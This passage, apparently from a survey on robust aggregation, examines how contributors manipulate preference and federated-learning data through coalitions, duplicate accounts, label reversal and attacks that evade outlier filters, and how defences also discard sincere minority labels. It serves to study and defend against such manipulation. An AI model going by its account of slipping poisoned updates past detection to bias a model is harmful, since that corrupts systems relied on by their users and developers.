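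Resistance to manipulation is weakest along the dimension on which people are most divided, so voters gain by exaggerating their positions on it. If many exaggerate, voters appear even more divided, which strengthens the incentive to exaggerate. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that this could lead voters to ignore every other dimension. They suggest rescaling the coordinates to weaken pulls along the divisive dimension, but leave open whether a suitable scaling always exists and how to compute it.

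### Coalitions and extra accounts

When a model is set by the coordinate-by-coordinate median, no one can gain by misreporting alone, but a coalition can. Suppose three people want (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median of each coordinate is 0, so the result is (0, 0, 0), which is at a distance of 1 from what each person wants. If the first two both report (½, ½, 0), that becomes the result. Their distances fall to 0.71, while the third person's rises to 1.22.

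For a single number, the median is group-strategyproof, but this guarantee holds only if the analyst knows how many people are reporting. Suppose three contributors honestly report 2, 4 and 9, so the median is 4. If the contributor at 9 opens two more accounts and reports 9 from each, the median becomes 9. Every reported value is still honest, but three of the five reports come from one person. The extra accounts also raise this contributor's chance of winning an equal-odds random dictatorship from 33 to 60 percent.

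In a larger group, the effect of extra accounts on the median depends on how people's values are spread. Suppose 101 people each want a different whole number from 0 to 100. If the person who wants 100 opens ten extra accounts, the median rises only from 50 to 55, and that person's chance of winning the lottery rises from 1 to 10 percent. But if 51 people want 0 and 50 want 100, two extra accounts at 100 move the median from 0 to 100.

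One rule that does resist extra accounts chooses the lowest report. Extra reports above the lowest have no effect, and any below it only pull the result further from what their owner wants. However, a single attacker can make the result as low as they like, so a rule that prevents self-interested people from gaining from extra accounts can still fail completely against one person who wants to do damage.

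A contributor can also gain influence by sending the same data more than once. Project-and-fit replaces each contributor's labels with that contributor's best-fitting model, so Dana's scores of 1, 1 and 0 become three 1s, which outnumber Eli's two 0s. If Eli submits both pages twice, Eli wins by four to three. *Strategyproof Facility Location Mechanisms with Richer Action Spaces* (Yan and Chen, 2020) solves this by counting people instead of labels. The analyst takes one median per person, then the median of those values together with fixed values called phantoms. Contributors then gain nothing by duplicating or hiding data, but someone with three examples has as much influence as someone with 3,000.

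This requires the analyst to know which reports come from the same person. Yan and Chen prove that if the analyst doesn't, the only strategyproof rules always publish the same number. Each report might come from a different person, so a strategyproof rule has to be a generalised median of all the reports. But if the result of such a rule can change, someone who secretly owns several reports can gain by changing one of them, as Dana did under the pooled median.

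### Identity checks and account limits

An identity check can stop one person from counting as ten, but it can't stop ten real people from agreeing on what to report or an organisation from paying them to do so. It may also exclude people who lack the right documents or don't want a company to link their political opinions to their names.

A limit on comparisons per account restricts unusually active labelers, but without identity checks it only changes how many accounts a manipulator needs. If a dataset has 100,000 comparisons and each account may supply 100, controlling 5 percent of the data takes 50 accounts. Those accounts could do much more harm if labelers choose their own tasks, because they could supply half the comparisons on a subject that has 10,000. Random assignment would limit them to about 5 percent of the comparisons on any subject.

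In federated learning, where contributors send updates to a shared model, *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) explains that the tolerable share of attackers applies to each round, not to everyone who has registered. If 50 of 1,000 registered contributors work together, they make up 5 percent of the total, but they make up half of a 100-participant round if they all join it. Some robust rules also need a minimum number of participants in every round.

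Developers can reduce the influence of accounts that seem unreliable, but a coalition can exploit this too. Huang and colleagues' method for inconsistent feedback assumes that each comparison has one true preference, and estimates that preference and each annotator's reliability from the votes. If three of the five annotators on a task always vote together, the method will tend to treat their choice as the true preference and rate the other two as less reliable. It offers some protection against a single liar who tips a close vote, because it gives less weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators disagree.

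### When sincere minorities look like attackers

Corruption-robust methods can't distinguish an honest minority from an equally large group of attackers who send the same data. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) proves a strong version of this. In this field, "Byzantine" describes participants who may send anything.

Suppose 80 of 100 contributors report 0 and the other 20 report 1. A rule that meets the standard robustness condition for up to 20 attackers has to publish 0, because the 20 might all be attackers and the other 80 agree. But if everyone was honest, the true average was 0.2, so the published value is too low by 0.2. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* uses this example to prove a lower bound on the error, and that bound grows with the number of attackers the rule is built to tolerate.

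Trimming has a similar effect on preference data. If 80 of 100 honest labels favour answer A, discarding the least plausible 10 percent removes ten votes for B. This raises A's share from 80 to 89 percent and the estimated difference in rewards from 1.39 to 2.08. Discarding 20 percent removes all the votes for B.

Methods that flag suspicious labels may also flag many sincere ones. The method that Luo and colleagues tested on a language model flagged 30–31 percent of the reversed labels, but also 11–13 percent of the others. Between half and three-quarters of the labels it flagged had not been reversed. The paper doesn't report whether these came disproportionately from people with minority views.

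*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) gives more direct evidence. It trains a reward model for each minority group using only the group's labels that differ from a general reward model's output, which make up about a third to a half of the data. A trimming filter would tend to discard the same labels. Some of them are probably mistakes, so their share of the data doesn't measure how many sincere minority views a filter would remove.

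Some developers deliberately reduce the influence of minority preferences. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025) does this to bring image generators closer to the general public's taste, while acknowledging that a minority label can reflect a mistake or a difference in taste.

Simple majority votes also lose minority views, some groups' more than others'. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) finds that most demographic groups consistently consider some content unsafe that the majority labels safe. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) compares annotators' own labels with the combined ones and reports average agreement scores of 0.42 for political moderates, 0.40 for conservatives and 0.38 for liberals, but the differences were not statistically significant.

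A filter may also miss the lies it was meant to remove. *Fairis* (2026) points out that many robust methods look for outliers, but someone who wants to make a model unfair can send updates that look ordinary and barely change the model's overall accuracy.

Protecting minority views can give strategic contributors new opportunities. The 2026 paper on annotators' safety policies suggests adding each underrepresented group's rules to the majority's, so that the model treats content as harmful if any group does. A group that wanted to suppress a subject could then label it unsafe, and the majority could not outvote them.
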